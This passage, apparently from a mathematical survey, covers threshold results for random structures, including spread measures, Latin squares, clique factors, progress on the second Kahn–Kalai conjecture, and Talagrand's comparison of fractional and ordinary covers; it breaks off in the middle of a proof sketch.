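They start by treating the rows and columns as the two sides of a complete bipartite graph, so that each cell is an edge. The cells with a given symbol form a perfect matching, and a Latin square divides all n² edges into n perfect matchings. Any bipartite graph in which every vertex has exactly d neighbours can be divided into d perfect matchings. So it is enough to divide the cells at random into such graphs, reserve d symbols for each graph, and then divide each graph into perfect matchings in any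 way, giving each matching one of the reserved symbols. A given cell is in a given graph with probability about d/n, so it receives a given symbol with at most about that probability, however the graphs are divided into matchings.

A random division makes the degrees only approximately equal, so the proof has to correct them. When d is of order log n, all the deviations are simultaneously small enough for the corrections to succeed. This gives a spread of order (log n)/n, and applying the theorem adds a second logarithmic factor.

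Jain and Pham (2022), in *Optimal thresholds for Latin squares, Steiner Triple Systems, and edge colorings*, removed the extra factor by continuing the division until d is a constant, repeatedly splitting each piece into a fixed number of smaller regular ones. Once the degrees are below log n, some vertices will almost certainly deviate too far, so Jain and Pham condition on no vertex doing so. This event has exponentially small probability, so conditioning on it could ruin the spread.

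They control the damage with a bound from the proof of the Lovász Local Lemma, a standard tool for avoiding many unlikely events that are mostly independent. If each bad event has probability at most b, and N of the bad events share a random choice with the event of interest, then conditioning raises the probability of that event by a factor of at most e^(6bN). For a small set of cells, N is small, so the spread worsens only slightly. The correction step in Kang and colleagues' version roughly doubled the spread parameter, which is harmless once but not in every round. Jain and Pham take the edges for their corrections from a small random reserve, so the losses over all the rounds stay bounded.

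Their distribution is O(1/n)-spread, and the threshold is of order (log n)/n. Peter Keevash independently proved the same result in *The optimal edge-colouring threshold* (2022) by analysing a randomised greedy process.

Both proofs also settle the threshold for *Steiner triple systems*. These are collections of triples from n points in which every pair lies in exactly one triple, and they exist when n leaves remainder 1 or 3 on division by 6. If each triple is available with probability p, the threshold is again of order (log n)/n. Kang and colleagues had already reduced this problem to one closely related to the first. They split the points into three nearly equal groups and used some of the random triples to cover most of the awkward pairs. This left a nearly complete regular bipartite graph between two of the groups, whose edges had to be coloured using the points of the third.

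Larger blocks are much harder. Kang and colleagues conjectured a threshold of order n^(−q+r)·log n for designs in which every set of r points lies in exactly one block of q points. The survey *Refined Absorption* (2025) lists the known cases as r = 1, which is Shamir's problem, and the triple systems. Any non-trivial upper bound implies that these designs exist, which Keevash first proved in general in 2014. For r = 2, Kelly's notes of June 2026 give a bound by Delcourt, Kelly and Postle of n^(−(q−6)/2). For blocks of ten points, this bound is n^(−2), while the conjectured threshold is about n^(−8). For blocks of six points or fewer, the bound is trivial.

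### Random parts of dense graphs

Many classical theorems guarantee that a sufficiently dense graph contains some large structure. For example, Dirac's theorem of 1952 guarantees a Hamiltonian cycle whenever each of the n ≥ 3 vertices has at least n/2 neighbours. In a *robust* version of such a theorem, a sparse random selection of the graph's edges is still likely to contain the structure. Proving a robust version is a threshold problem in which the ground set X is the edge set of the dense graph, rather than the set of all possible edges.

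*Robustness of the Sauer-Spencer Theorem* (2025) is a recent example. The original 1978 theorem guarantees a copy of any n-vertex graph H with maximum degree Δ in every n-vertex graph where each vertex has fewer than n/(2Δ) non-neighbours. In the robust version, a random part of such a graph, with density C·n^(−1/m)·log n, contains H, where m is defined as in Kelly's bound.

For a Hamiltonian cycle on 1,000 vertices, the dense graph has more than 375,000 edges. Keeping each edge at random with probability (ln n)/n, ignoring the constant C, leaves only about 2,600.

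In a complete graph, one can place H at random and use symmetry to compute the spread, but an arbitrary dense graph need not be symmetric. The proof therefore uses a spread version of the *blow-up lemma*, a standard tool for fitting large structures into dense graphs. This version gives a random placement of H whose spread matches that in the complete graph up to a constant factor.

### Aiming for near-certainty

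At the threshold, the structure is missing half the time. To keep the failure probability below ε, Park and Pham's original argument needs a density of order q·(log ℓ + ε^(−c)), with c about 2. Bell replaced this with

p = 48·q·log₂(ℓ/ε).

A simple way to get a logarithm of 1/ε is to repeat the entire search with fresh random elements until it succeeds. Each attempt fails less than half the time, so log₂(1/ε) attempts are enough, but this factor multiplies the log ℓ from each search. Bell repeats individual rounds instead. A round is successful if the cost of its large fragments is at most twice the bound on their expected cost, which happens more than half the time. After an unsuccessful round, Bell keeps the same size limit and draws another portion. The search needs only about log₂ ℓ successful rounds, and with probability at least 1 − ε they occur within the first 6·log₂(ℓ/ε) rounds.

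For ℓ = 1,000 and a failure probability of one in a million, Bell's formula gives about 1,435q, compared with 1,755q for repeating the whole search. At a failure probability of one in a thousand, repeating the search still gives a slightly smaller bound, so the gain from Bell's formula is mainly asymptotic.

The example of 1,000 blocks of 100 points shows that the form log(ℓ/ε) is optimal. The probability that some block contains no chosen point is roughly 1,000·e^(−100p) when it is small, so reducing it to ε requires p ≈ 0.01·ln(1,000/ε). Increasing the probability that every block contains a chosen point from 50% to 99.9% requires raising p from 0.070 to 0.129.

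### Explicit constants

The best bound for practical values of ℓ comes from Bryan Park and Jan Vondrák's *A simple proof of the non-uniform Kahn-Kalai conjecture*:

p_c ≤ 1 − (1 − q)^(4.5·⌊log₂(2ℓ)⌋),

where the brackets mean rounding down. Part of the improvement over Bell's factor of 8 comes from a detail in the count of large fragments. Only unions W ∪ T that contain a complete hyperedge contribute to it, so the bound on the expected cost carries an extra factor, the probability that a random set contains a hyperedge. If that probability is above 1/2 there is nothing left to prove. Otherwise the factor at least halves the bound.

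For ℓ = 1,000 the exponent is 45, so p_c is at most 45q, compared with 88q from Bell's formula. Tran and Vu's bound has the smaller leading constant, 3.998, but it also has a large additional term, so it improves on another bound from the same note, 4q·log₂(7ℓ), only when ℓ exceeds about 2^1,000,000.

Take perfect matchings between two sets of 1,000 vertices, where q lies between 0.002705 and 0.002718. The theorem then places the threshold in the interval

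0.0027 ≤ p_c ≤ 0.115.

That range corresponds to an average of 2.7 to 115 neighbours, and the true value is about 8. Tran and Vu's comparison for Hamiltonian cycles shows a similar gap. The threshold there is at most about 0.26·q·log₂ n for large n, so even the constant 3.998 is about fifteen times larger than necessary.

When q is not small, the upper bound can be barely better than the trivial p_c < 1. For the five-person committee, where q ≈ 0.377 and ℓ = 3, the formula gives p_c ≤ 0.986, while the true value is 1/2. *When do the Kahn-Kalai Bounds Provide Nontrivial Information?* (2024) studies this problem for sequences of properties in which ℓ grows. The bound K·q·log ℓ improves on p_c < 1 only if q is below 1/(K·log ℓ).

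Park and Vondrák's version also lets each element have its own probability, and De Silva and Gao developed a notion of spread for this setting. They tested it on perfect matchings in random graphs whose vertices are divided into groups, with a different edge probability for each pair of groups. Their criterion gives the right order in many cases but not all.

One of their counterexamples has two groups of vertices that differ in size by two, say 499 and 501. All edges that touch the smaller group are present. If the larger group contains even one edge, the graph has a perfect matching, because the other 499 vertices in that group can be matched with the 499 in the smaller group. The larger group has 125,250 possible edges, so an edge probability of 0.0000055 gives even odds of a perfect matching. The criterion requires a probability of order (log n)/n, or about 0.014.

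### Clique factors and smaller logarithms

The constant is not the only source of slack. As with triangle factors, the theorem's logarithm is too large for every *clique factor*, which splits all n vertices into disjoint complete graphs on r ≥ 3 vertices. Here q is of order n^(−2/r), and the theorem multiplies it by log n. The real threshold has a much smaller power of the logarithm:

| Size of the cliques | q(F) | Factor from the theorem | True factor | True factor for n = 1,000,000 |
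|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | n^(−2/3) | log n | (log n)^(1/3) | 2.4 |
| 4 | n^(−1/2) | log n | (log n)^(1/6) | 1.5 |
| 5 | n^(−2/5) | log n | (log n)^(1/10) | 1.3 |

For n = 1,000,000, the factor log n is 13.8. (The last column ignores constants, and whether r divides n.)

The smaller power comes from a comparison with Shamir's problem. Suppose that each possible clique were present independently with probability π = p^(r(r−1)/2), the probability that all its edges are present. Finding a clique factor would then be Shamir's problem, whose threshold is at π of order n^(−r+1)·log n. Solving for p means taking a root of order r(r − 1)/2, which gives the logarithm the power 2/(r(r − 1)). Real cliques can share edges, so they are not independent, but Oliver Riordan and Annika Heckel showed that the comparison is accurate enough for the upper bound.

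As Cohen Antonir and colleagues recount, Heckel, Kaufmann, Müller and Pasch proved that when random edges arrive one at a time, a triangle factor almost always appears as soon as every vertex lies in a triangle. This happens near p = (2·ln n/n²)^(1/3).

Some thresholds have no logarithmic factor. The *square* of a Hamiltonian cycle, in which each vertex is joined to the next two vertices instead of only the next one, has a threshold of order n^(−1/2), the same order as its q. At that density every vertex lies in about √n triangles, so there is no coupon-collector effect in which a few vertices remain uncovered. A lemma in *Robust Hamiltonicity* (2023) removes the logarithm in a similar way for certain cycle-like structures in hypergraphs.

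A more general criterion arrived in September 2026. A family of sets *shatters* a set D if every subset of D, including the empty one, is the intersection of D with some member of the family. The size of the largest shattered set is the family's *VC dimension*. Shangguan (2026), in *Thresholds and spread in set systems of bounded VC-dimension*, proved that

p_c ≤ C·q·log(d + 1)

if the minimal members have VC dimension at most d ≥ 1. The size ℓ no longer appears. If any two minimal members share at most one element, for instance, then d is at most 2 and the threshold is within a constant factor of q, however large the members are.

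Many of the structures above have a VC dimension too large to benefit. Given n − 1 disjoint edges between two sets of n vertices, any selection of them can be extended to a perfect matching that contains none of the others, because the leftover vertices can always be paired differently. So d is at least n − 1 and the factor is again log n, which is correct for perfect matchings. Triangle factors also shatter sets whose size is proportional to n, although their true logarithmic factor is smaller. Shangguan's criterion is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a small logarithmic factor.

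### Width, algorithms and formal proofs

Knowing that a threshold lies between q and K·q·log ℓ does not settle whether it is sharp or coarse, but a bound on its location can help. Perkins points out that the first bound for Latin squares, though rather weak, was enough to prove the threshold sharp, by a theorem of Ehud Friedgut, before anyone knew its order of magnitude.

The theorem does not provide an efficient way to find the structure either. The proof tracks the minimum fragments of all the hyperedges, and for perfect matchings between two sets of 1,000 vertices there are 1000! hyperedges, a number with 2,568 digits. A good spread measure does not solve this problem. Jain and Pham note that a computer can approximately sample from their distribution on Latin squares in polynomial time, but the sample is drawn without regard to the lists and will almost never obey a given set of random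 lists.

The theorem of Frankston and colleagues is a challenge problem on the website of Lean, a widely used program for checking proofs by computer. The formal statement comes from a collection at Imperial College London based on papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, and adds the explicit assumption that ℓ(F) is at least 2. The file has Lean's placeholder "sorry" in place of a proof. The challenge does not include Park and Pham's theorem, and it is unclear whether anyone has completed a formal proof of either result.

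## The second conjecture, on copies of a given graph, from 2006 to 2026

For the property of containing a copy of a given graph H, Kahn and Kalai's second conjecture would make it unnecessary to rule out every cheap cover. It replaces q(F) by the graphic expectation threshold p_E(H), the smallest density at which every subgraph of H with at least one edge has an expected count of at least 1/2:

p_c(H) ≤ K · p_E(H) · log |V(H)|.

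Since the copies of any one subgraph of H form a cover, p_E(H) ≤ q(F) ≤ p_c(H).

Park and Pham's proof does not produce covers of this kind, because the fragments it collects can have many shapes. Most work on the second conjecture has therefore started from the fractional theorem of 2019.

### Copies of one graph inside another

In 2022 Mossel and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture with a somewhat larger number in place of p_E(H). They observed that a random graph containing H must contain at least as many copies of any smaller graph J as H does. Their version therefore requires the expected number of copies of J to be at least half the number in H, rather than at least 1/2. For a perfect matching on 1,000 vertices, which has 500 edges, the expected number of edges must then be at least 250.

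The smallest density that satisfies this stronger condition for every J is still a lower bound on p_c(H), again by Markov's inequality. Mossel and colleagues showed that p_c(H) exceeds this bound by at most a factor of order log e(H), where e(H) is the number of edges of H. Dubroff, Kahn and Park (2025) explain in *On the "second" Kahn–Kalai conjecture* that the bound also equals q_f(F), where F is the property of containing H. The second conjecture would therefore follow if q_f(F) were always at most a constant times p_E(H).

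To compare the two, Mossel and colleagues used an identity for a random copy of H. Write N(G,J) for the number of copies of J in G, and K_n for the complete graph on n vertices. Choose a copy S of H in K_n uniformly at random, and fix a set A of edges that form a graph J. Then

P(S contains A) = N(H,J) / N(K_n,J).

Every possible S contains exactly N(H,J) copies of J. By symmetry, all N(K_n,J) copies of J in K_n have the same chance of lying inside S. Those chances add up to N(H,J), so each is the ratio above.

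For example, a perfect matching on 1,000 vertices contains 124,750 pairs of edges, and K_1000 contains 124,251,374,250 pairs of disjoint edges. The chance that a random perfect matching contains two given disjoint edges is therefore 1 in 996,003. Choosing a partner for one vertex and then for another gives the same probability, 1/(999 · 997).

By the identity, the uniform distribution on copies of H is a-spread exactly when N(H,J) ≤ a^e(J) · N(K_n,J) for every graph J. The right-hand side is the expected number of copies of J in the random graph G(n,a), so the condition is that H contains no more copies of any J than G(n,a) does on average.

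Let p₁(H) be the smallest density at which every nonempty subgraph of H has an expected count of at least 1. This is Kahn and Kalai's original version of p_E(H), and it is at most twice p_E(H). Dubroff, Kahn and Park conjecture that there is a constant K such that, for all graphs H and J,

N(H,J) ≤ the expected number of copies of J in G(n, K·p₁(H)).

This *counting conjecture* is that the uniform distribution on copies of H is K·p₁(H)-spread. Together with the 2019 theorem, it implies the second conjecture. It concerns a fixed graph H, and randomness appears only in the formula for an average.

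Perfect matchings satisfy it easily. When n is 1,000, the expected number of single edges reaches 1 at p = 0.000002, a density far too low to produce the 500 edges of a perfect matching. But H also counts as a subgraph of itself, and the expected number of perfect matchings reaches 1 only at about p = 0.0027, which raises p₁(H) to that value. At that density, the random graph has about 1,360 edges on average.

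### Packing disjoint copies

The same thing happens whenever H contains many copies of J that do not share edges. Suppose there are b of them, and let μ be the expected number of copies of J at density p₁(H). The union of the b copies is itself a subgraph of H, so its expected count must be at least 1. There are at most N(K_n,J) choose b ways to place such a union. Multiplying this by the probability that all its edges are present gives at most (eμ/b)^b, so

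b ≤ e·μ.

The number of edge-disjoint copies is therefore within a constant factor of what the counting conjecture allows. Only copies that overlap heavily could violate it. For example, a complete graph on 100 vertices contains 161,700 triangles, but at most 1,650 of them can be edge-disjoint.

In August 2025 Dubroff, Kahn and Park controlled the overlaps well enough to prove that q_f(F) is at most of order p_E(H)·(log n)² for every H. Combined with the 2019 theorem, this gives

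p_c(H) ≤ K · p_E(H) · log |V(H)| · (log n)².

Peter Keevash and colleagues had earlier called the conjecture "widely open" even with the logarithm replaced by n^(o(1)), a factor that grows more slowly than every fixed positive power of n.

To count the copies of J in H, Dubroff, Kahn and Park build J by adding one group of vertices at a time. They choose the groups so that the expected number of ways to add a whole group is at least 1, but once some of its vertices are in place, the expected number of ways to add the rest is below 1. A large cluster of overlapping extensions would then be a subgraph with a very small expected count, which H cannot contain. The packing argument limits the number of separate clusters.

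One of the extra logarithms comes from using the worst case at every stage, although most partial copies of J have far fewer extensions than the worst one. The other arises because the estimate for a cluster counts labelled copies, and a graph with many symmetries has many more labelled copies than unlabelled ones. Dubroff, Kahn and Park limit the symmetries by showing that a graph with very many of them must contain the graph version of a large sunflower. They conjecture a stronger bound of this type, and think one is probably needed to remove the second logarithm.

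They also proved the second conjecture in full when p_E(H) is below 1/(3n). In that range H cannot contain a cycle, because the expected number of cycles of any given length would be too small.

### Cliques, cycles and trees inside H

Their companion paper of October 2025, *On the "second" Kahn–Kalai Conjecture: cliques, cycles, and trees*, proves the counting conjecture for J inside an arbitrary H when J is a complete graph (clique), a cycle, or a forest in which no vertex has more than a fixed number of neighbours. For forests, the constant depends on that number.

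Cliques are the easiest case. Take J to be a triangle, and suppose that p₁(H) is below n^(−2/3). Each triangle in H then shares an edge with at most nine others. If it shared an edge with more, the union of these triangles would have too many edges for its number of vertices, and its expected count would be below 1. A largest collection of edge-disjoint triangles in H has at most e·μ members, and every triangle in H shares an edge with one of them. So H contains at most 10e·μ triangles, or about 27μ. Quadrupling the density multiplies the expected number of triangles by 64, which exceeds the required factor of about 27.

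At higher densities, Dubroff, Kahn and Park argue by contradiction. If H had too many cliques, repeatedly deleting vertices that lie in few of them would leave a graph in which every vertex lies in many. Each vertex would then have so many neighbours that this graph would have an expected count below 1.

Even for paths, the proof is much longer. One can bound the number of paths whose vertices have few neighbours in H by extending them one vertex at a time. Paths through vertices with unusually many neighbours are harder to bound. Dubroff, Kahn and Park count each of these paths together with the extra edges at its vertices, which makes the combined graph rare enough to bound. They write that a simpler argument even for paths would be welcome.

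These results restrict J and leave H arbitrary, but the second conjecture for a given H needs the counting bound for every J inside H. Dubroff, Kahn and Park say they now tend to believe the counting conjecture, contrary to their initial opinion, although the difficulty of the simple cases might suggest that it is false.

### A coupon-collector effect in small graphs

None of this explains when the remaining logarithm is needed. In every known example where p_c(H) was much larger than q_f(F), the graph H covered more than half of the n vertices. The coupon-collector effect came from the last few vertices to be covered. Kahn, Nina Kamčev and Quentin Dubroff each asked whether the gap could also be large for a small H.

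It can, as Dubroff (2026) proved in *Thresholds vs. expectation thresholds for non-spanning graphs*. For some constant c > 0 and every m ≤ n, there is a graph H with m vertices for which

p_c(H) > c · q_f(F) · √(log m).

The construction starts with a random graph on t vertices in which each vertex has exactly four neighbours. For every pair of these vertices, it adds a new vertex joined to both. With t = 100 there are 4,950 pairs, so H has 5,050 vertices, about half a percent of the number in a random graph with a million vertices.

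Dubroff shows that q_f(F) is at most a constant times 1/√n. At p = 1/√n, two given vertices of the random graph have one common neighbour on average, but have none with probability about 37%. A given set of 100 vertices contains 4,950 pairs, so on average about 1,820 pairs have no common neighbour. For n = 1,000,000, this average number of pairs falls to 1 only when p reaches about 0.0029, nearly three times 1/√n. The logarithm appears under a square root because the average number of common neighbours grows as p².

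A random graph contains very many sets of 100 vertices, so in one of them every pair might have a common neighbour by chance. But H also requires edges among the original t vertices, which limits the number of sets that qualify. At p = C/√n, the expected number of sets with the required edges is at most C^(2t), while the probability that all pairs in such a set have distinct common neighbours is at most about exp(−e^(−C²)·t(t − 1)/2). For t = 100 and n = 1,000,000, multiplying the two bounds shows that at p = 0.0018 the random graph contains H with probability below 10^(−33).

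So the coupon-collector effect can occur among pairs of vertices in a small part of the graph. For these graphs, the factor √(log m) is correct up to a constant. It is not known whether another small graph could have a gap of the full order log m. Dubroff would be more interested in a proof that none can than in an example.

### Tran's cores and blocks

In September 2026 Tuan Tran removed one of the two extra logarithms in *Fractional expectation thresholds and the "second" Kahn–Kalai conjecture* (2026). For every H, the uniform distribution on its copies is C·p₁(H)·log(2e(H))-spread, where C is a constant. The 2019 theorem then gives, with a different constant,

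p_c(H) ≤ C · p_E(H) · (log(2e(H)))².

Dubroff, Kahn and Park take a separate decomposition for each J. Tran decomposes H once, in a way that works for every J.

Set a = 64e·p₁(H), and let S be a uniformly random copy of H. If the distribution of S is a-spread, the argument is finished. Otherwise, some edge set A lies in S with probability greater than a^|A|. Tran picks an A that maximizes the ratio of that probability to a^|A|, and calls the graph it forms the *ratio-maximizing core* of H.

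The core has fewer than 1/64 of H's edges. Suppose the core has t edges and H has r. The core's expected count at density p₁(H) is at least 1, so its ratio can exceed 1 only if H contains more than (64e)^t copies of the core. But H has at most (er/t)^t sets of t edges, so t < r/64.

The rest of H is spread once the position of the core is known. Let T be a fixed copy of the core and U a set of other edges. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that S contains U, given that it contains T, is a^|U| times the ratio for T ∪ U divided by the ratio for T. This is at most a^|U|, because the ratio for T is the largest possible. Alweiss and colleagues had used a similar idea for sunflowers.

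Tran then applies the same procedure to the core, and continues until the distribution of the last core is a-spread. Removing each core from the preceding graph divides H into *blocks*. Every step reduces the number of edges by a factor of more than 64, so H has at most 1 + log₆₄ e(H) blocks. A graph with a million edges, for example, has at most four.

To return to H, one chooses a random copy of the last core and then adds the other blocks in reverse order, each chosen uniformly among the possible extensions. By symmetry, the result is a uniformly random copy of H. If the copy contains s given edges, each of them lies in exactly one block, so there are L^s ways to assign them to the L blocks. Each assignment occurs with probability at most a^s, so the copy contains all s edges with probability at most (L·a)^s. The uniform distribution on copies of H is therefore L·a-spread, and the factor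 L is the remaining extra logarithm.

### Dense graphs and trees

Tran removes that factor too for two large classes of graphs, proving the second conjecture in full for them. One class consists of graphs whose average degree is at least the logarithm of their maximum degree.

Let Δ be the maximum degree of H, and let J be connected with v vertices. There are at most n ways to place the first vertex of J in H. The other vertices can then be placed one at a time along a spanning tree of J, with at most Δ choices each, so there are at most n·Δ^(v−1) placements of J in H.

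Another count uses a largest collection of vertex-disjoint copies of J in H. Every copy of J in H shares a vertex with this collection, since otherwise it could be added. The placement can therefore start at a vertex of the collection instead of at any of the n vertices. The packing argument bounds the size of the collection, and thus the number of starting points.

Tran uses whichever bound is smaller to show that the uniform distribution on copies of H is C·Δ^(2/d)·p₁(H)-spread, where d is the largest average degree of any subgraph of H. If d is at least ln Δ, then Δ^(2/d) is at most e², or about 7.4. In a regular graph, where all vertices have the same degree, d equals Δ and the factor never exceeds 2.1. The second conjecture therefore holds with a single constant for all regular graphs, including perfect matchings, Hamiltonian cycles and their squares, clique factors and hypercubes.

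The other class is trees. A tree has average degree below 2, but some of its vertices can have very many neighbours, so the factor Δ^(2/d) can be enormous. Tran instead adds up the placements of all possible trees J in H at once, with a weight that decreases with the size of J. Tran roots H at a vertex to build this sum branch by branch and compare it with its largest terms.

If one chooses a subtree below each vertex of H, the chosen subtrees with j edges can overlap, but Tran sorts them into at most j + 1 groups of vertex-disjoint subtrees. The packing argument bounds the number of subtrees of each shape in a group. There are at most 4^j shapes of rooted tree with j edges, so suitable weights keep the whole sum of order n, with no dependence on the degrees.

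For individual trees with bounded degrees, Tran's theorem only recovers the order of the threshold known from Montgomery's theorem, but it also covers trees with large degrees. If a tree in a random graph on n = 1,000,000 vertices has a vertex with 1,000 neighbours, p_E is at least 0.00036, about 26 times (ln n)/n, and p_E still determines the threshold up to a logarithmic factor. The theorem does not answer the question Dubroff, Kahn and Park asked about trees of unbounded degree inside an arbitrary H, because it requires H itself to be a tree.

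Dubroff's small graphs belong to neither of these two classes, because they contain cycles and their average degree is 4, while the original t vertices have degree t + 3. For these graphs, Dubroff's bound on q_f(F) is enough to confirm the conjecture.

### The coupling conjecture

Tran's bound for general H multiplies the spread parameter by the number of blocks, and the 2019 theorem then multiplies the result by another logarithm. Tran proposes a way to make the blocks' contribution to the density additive instead.

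The *coupling conjecture* concerns a random set B that is a-spread and has at most r elements, and an independent p-random subset X_p. It states that if p is at least C·a·log(2r), one can generate B ∪ X_p and a (p + C·a)-random subset together so that the second contains the first with probability at least 3/4. In other words, if X_p is dense enough, a slightly denser random set can usually be made to contain both X_p and B.

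An extra density of order a is plausible because each element belongs to B with probability at most a. But the noise has to be there first. In the example of 1,000 blocks of 100 points each, if B consists of one random point from each block, a random set that contains B must contain a point from every block, which takes a density of about 7a.

To prove the second conjecture from this, start with a random copy of H and add random edges of density p₀, where p₀ is of order a·log e(H). Given the position of the core, the largest block of the copy is a-spread, so the coupling absorbs it into the random edges at an extra density of C·a. The next block is then absorbed in the same way, and so on until no part of the original copy is left. There are at most 1 + log₆₄ e(H) blocks, so the final density is

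p₀ + C·a·(1 + log₆₄ e(H)).

Both terms are of order p_E(H)·log e(H). Tran also shows that, with a slightly larger p₀, the probability that at least one coupling fails is at most 1/4. The final random graph therefore contains H with probability at least 3/4, as the second conjecture requires.

Applying the coupling conjecture once to a spread measure would also prove the 2019 theorem. Tran reports verifying the conjecture for several kinds of distribution, including uniformly random spanning trees. Tran also cites a related result by Li, who proved that an a-spread set can always be enclosed in the union of two a-random subsets. However, the two subsets may depend on each other, so their union need not behave like random noise.

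### The general case in October 2026

About a month after Tran's paper, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results by an unreleased model. The index, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists one as "The second Kahn–Kalai conjecture with an edge-count bound". The title suggests the form with log e(H) that Tran uses, which implies the form with log |V(H)| because a graph has fewer than |V(H)|² edges. The model therefore appears to have proved the conjecture for every H.

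The counting conjecture is stronger than the second conjecture. Since q_f(F) ≤ p_c(H), the second conjecture implies only that q_f(F) is at most of order p_E(H)·log e(H), which Tran had already proved. The counting conjecture would remove the logarithm from this bound. OpenAI proved that q_f(F) is always at most a constant times q(F), so the counting conjecture is true if and only if q(F) is always at most a constant times p_E(H), as Kahn and Kalai asked in 2006.

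## Whether fractional and whole covers give the same threshold, from 2010 to 2026

In 2010 Talagrand conjectured that weighted and ordinary covers always give the same lower bound on a threshold, up to a constant factor. In symbols, there is a universal constant L such that

q_f(F) ≤ L · q(F)

for every nontrivial increasing property F. The reverse inequality q(F) ≤ q_f(F) is immediate. Until 2022 most work towards the Kahn–Kalai conjecture aimed at this comparison, because it would have turned the fractional theorem of 2019 into the full result.

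Talagrand's conjecture is about rounding, which means replacing a weighted cover with an ordinary one. Suppose a weighted cover gives each set S a weight g(S), and the sum Σ g(S)·p^|S| is at most 1/2. The conjecture says that there is then an ordinary cover for which the sum Σ (p/L)^|S| over its sets S, taken at the lower density p/L, is also at most 1/2.

### Which weights are hard to round

Let F consist of all sets with at least 10 of 1,000 points. Giving each single point weight 1/10 produces a fractional cover of cost 100p, which reaches 1/2 at p = 0.005. Raising all the weights to 1 would multiply the cost by ten. But the ten-element sets also cover F, and their cost reaches 1/2 at p ≈ 0.0042. A good whole cover may therefore consist entirely of sets that had no weight in the fractional cover. If F instead consists of all sets with at least k of n points, replacing the weighted points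 with the k-element sets lowers the p at which the cost reaches 1/2 by at most a factor of e.

Large sets are easy to round, because replacing p with p/4 divides the contribution of a k-element set, p^k, by 4^k. Suppose X has 1,000 elements and every set with positive weight has at least ten. Select each set independently with probability 1,000 times its weight, or with certainty if that number exceeds 1. The probability that a given member of F contains no selected set is then at most e^(−1000). F has at most 2^1000 members, so the selected sets almost certainly cover all of them. The expected sum of (p/4)^|S| over the selected sets S is below 0.0005.

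The difficulty therefore lies in sets with fewer than about log |X| elements. Talagrand proved the conjecture for weights on single elements and proposed two harder test cases. In the first, X is the set of possible edges of a graph, and all the weight is divided equally among complete graphs of one size. DeMarco and Kahn settled this case in 2015. In the second, the weights are on arbitrary pairs of elements. Frankston, Kahn and Park settled this case in 2022.

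### Selector processes

The next advance came from the problem Park and Pham were working on when they found their proof of the Kahn–Kalai conjecture. Suppose each member of F has one unit of mass spread over its elements, with a distribution that can differ between members. A random subset of X contains some of each member's mass. The amounts it contains, one for each member, form a *selector process*, and the problem concerns the largest of them.

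Talagrand conjectured that the random sets for which the largest total is far above its average have a small cover, and Park and Pham proved this. It follows that if F has no small cover at density q, a random set whose density is a large enough multiple of q has a good chance of containing a fixed share of some member's mass.

Comparing q_f with q requires capturing nearly all of the mass. Pham's sharp version of the theorem applies if F has no cover G with Σ_{S∈G} q^|S| ≤ 1/2. For any positive integer s with 16sq ≤ 1, a random set of density 16sq then captures all but a fraction 2^(−s) of some member's mass with probability at least 1/3.

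The example of 1,000 blocks of 100 points shows why the missing share falls exponentially with s. Each minimal member has one point in every block, and we give each of those points a mass of 1/1,000. A random set of density p can capture a share equal to the fraction of blocks it hits, which is about 1 − e^(−100p), so the missing share halves each time p rises by 0.007.

Pham's theorem also implies the Park–Pham bound. If each minimal member has at most ℓ elements and its mass is spread evenly over them, each element carries at least 1/ℓ of that mass. With s just above log₂ ℓ, some member is missing less than 1/ℓ of its mass and therefore no elements, so a density of order q·log ℓ is enough to capture a whole member.

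For the comparison with q_f, Dubroff, Kahn and Park (2024) proved Talagrand's conjecture for weights on sets of bounded size in *Note on a conjecture of Talagrand*. They used an intermediate version of the selector theorem by Bednorz, Martynek and Meller. Their loss in density grows like a power of the maximum size t, and Pham independently obtained a smaller loss, of order log(2t). Fischer and Person had shown how to handle larger sets by random sampling. Together these results allow t to be about log |X|, which gives a loss of order log log |X| for every property.

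### A bound that does not depend on the size of X

Park (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Comparison Between Expectation Thresholds and Fractional Expectation Thresholds*, replaced |X| by 1/q:

q_f(F) ≤ K · q(F) · max{1, log log(1/q(F))}.

Apart from the constant, this bound is never worse than the earlier one, because q is at least 1/(2|X|) and so log log(1/q) can't be much larger than log log |X|. It can be far smaller when X is huge but q is not tiny.

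The proof takes a weighted cover g with Σ_S g(S)p^|S| ≤ 1/2 and uses it to distribute the mass in Pham's theorem. For each member I, a set S contained in I is picked with probability proportional to |S|·g(S), and then a random element of S is picked. The mass of an element is the probability that it is picked.

Suppose F had no ordinary cover G with Σ_{S∈G} q^|S| ≤ 1/2 at q = p/(512s). By Pham's theorem, a random set Y of density 16sq = p/32 would contain all but 2^(−s) of some member's mass with probability at least 1/3. Most of the weighted sets inside that member, counted by |S|·g(S), would then lie almost entirely inside Y.

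However, for s of order log log(1/p), a set of k elements has less than a fraction 2·2^(−s) of its elements outside Y with probability at most (p/8)^k. The expected total of |S|·g(S) over all such sets is at most 1/8, so by Markov's inequality the total is below 1/2 with probability at least 3/4. In that case, every member is missing more than 2^(−s) of its mass. The probabilities 3/4 and 1/3 sum to more than 1, a contradiction.

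The double logarithm comes from the sets S that lie almost entirely inside Y. If all of S had to be in Y, the probability would be (p/32)^k. Allowing a few elements of S to lie outside Y raises it by a factor of up to about (32/p)^(2k/2^s), not counting the factor for choosing those elements. The factor (32/p)^(2k/2^s) stays below 2^k only if 2^s is at least of order log(1/p).

### Extracting cores

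Less than two weeks after Park's paper, Fang and Wang reduced the loss to an iterated logarithm:

q_f(F) ≤ 64 · log₂*(|X| + 2) · q(F).

Here log₂* x is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from x, to reach 1 or less. It is 5 both for a million and for a number with 19,000 digits. Their note also has a version with 9·log₂* ℓ(F) in place of 64·log₂*(|X| + 2).

Their proof converts the weighted cover into an ordinary one in small steps. Let H be the set of minimal members that still need covering. Let λ be a weighted cover of H that minimizes Σ λ(S)r^|S| at some density r, and let Z be that minimum. Take a second weighted cover η of H with Σ η(T)(r + q)^|T| ≤ B < 1, where r + q is a slightly higher density. For every set S in λ and every T in η, give the union S ∪ T the weight λ(S)·η(T).

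The unions form another weighted cover. Inside any member, their weights add up to at least the product of the two original totals, and both of those are at least 1. If the sets S and T were always disjoint, the new cover would cost at most B·Z at density r. That is less than Z, although λ was supposed to be the cheapest. So the sets of the two covers must overlap substantially, and the calculation produces a nonempty set U, the *core*, with

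q^|U| ≤ B · (cost at r of the sets in λ that contain U) / Z.

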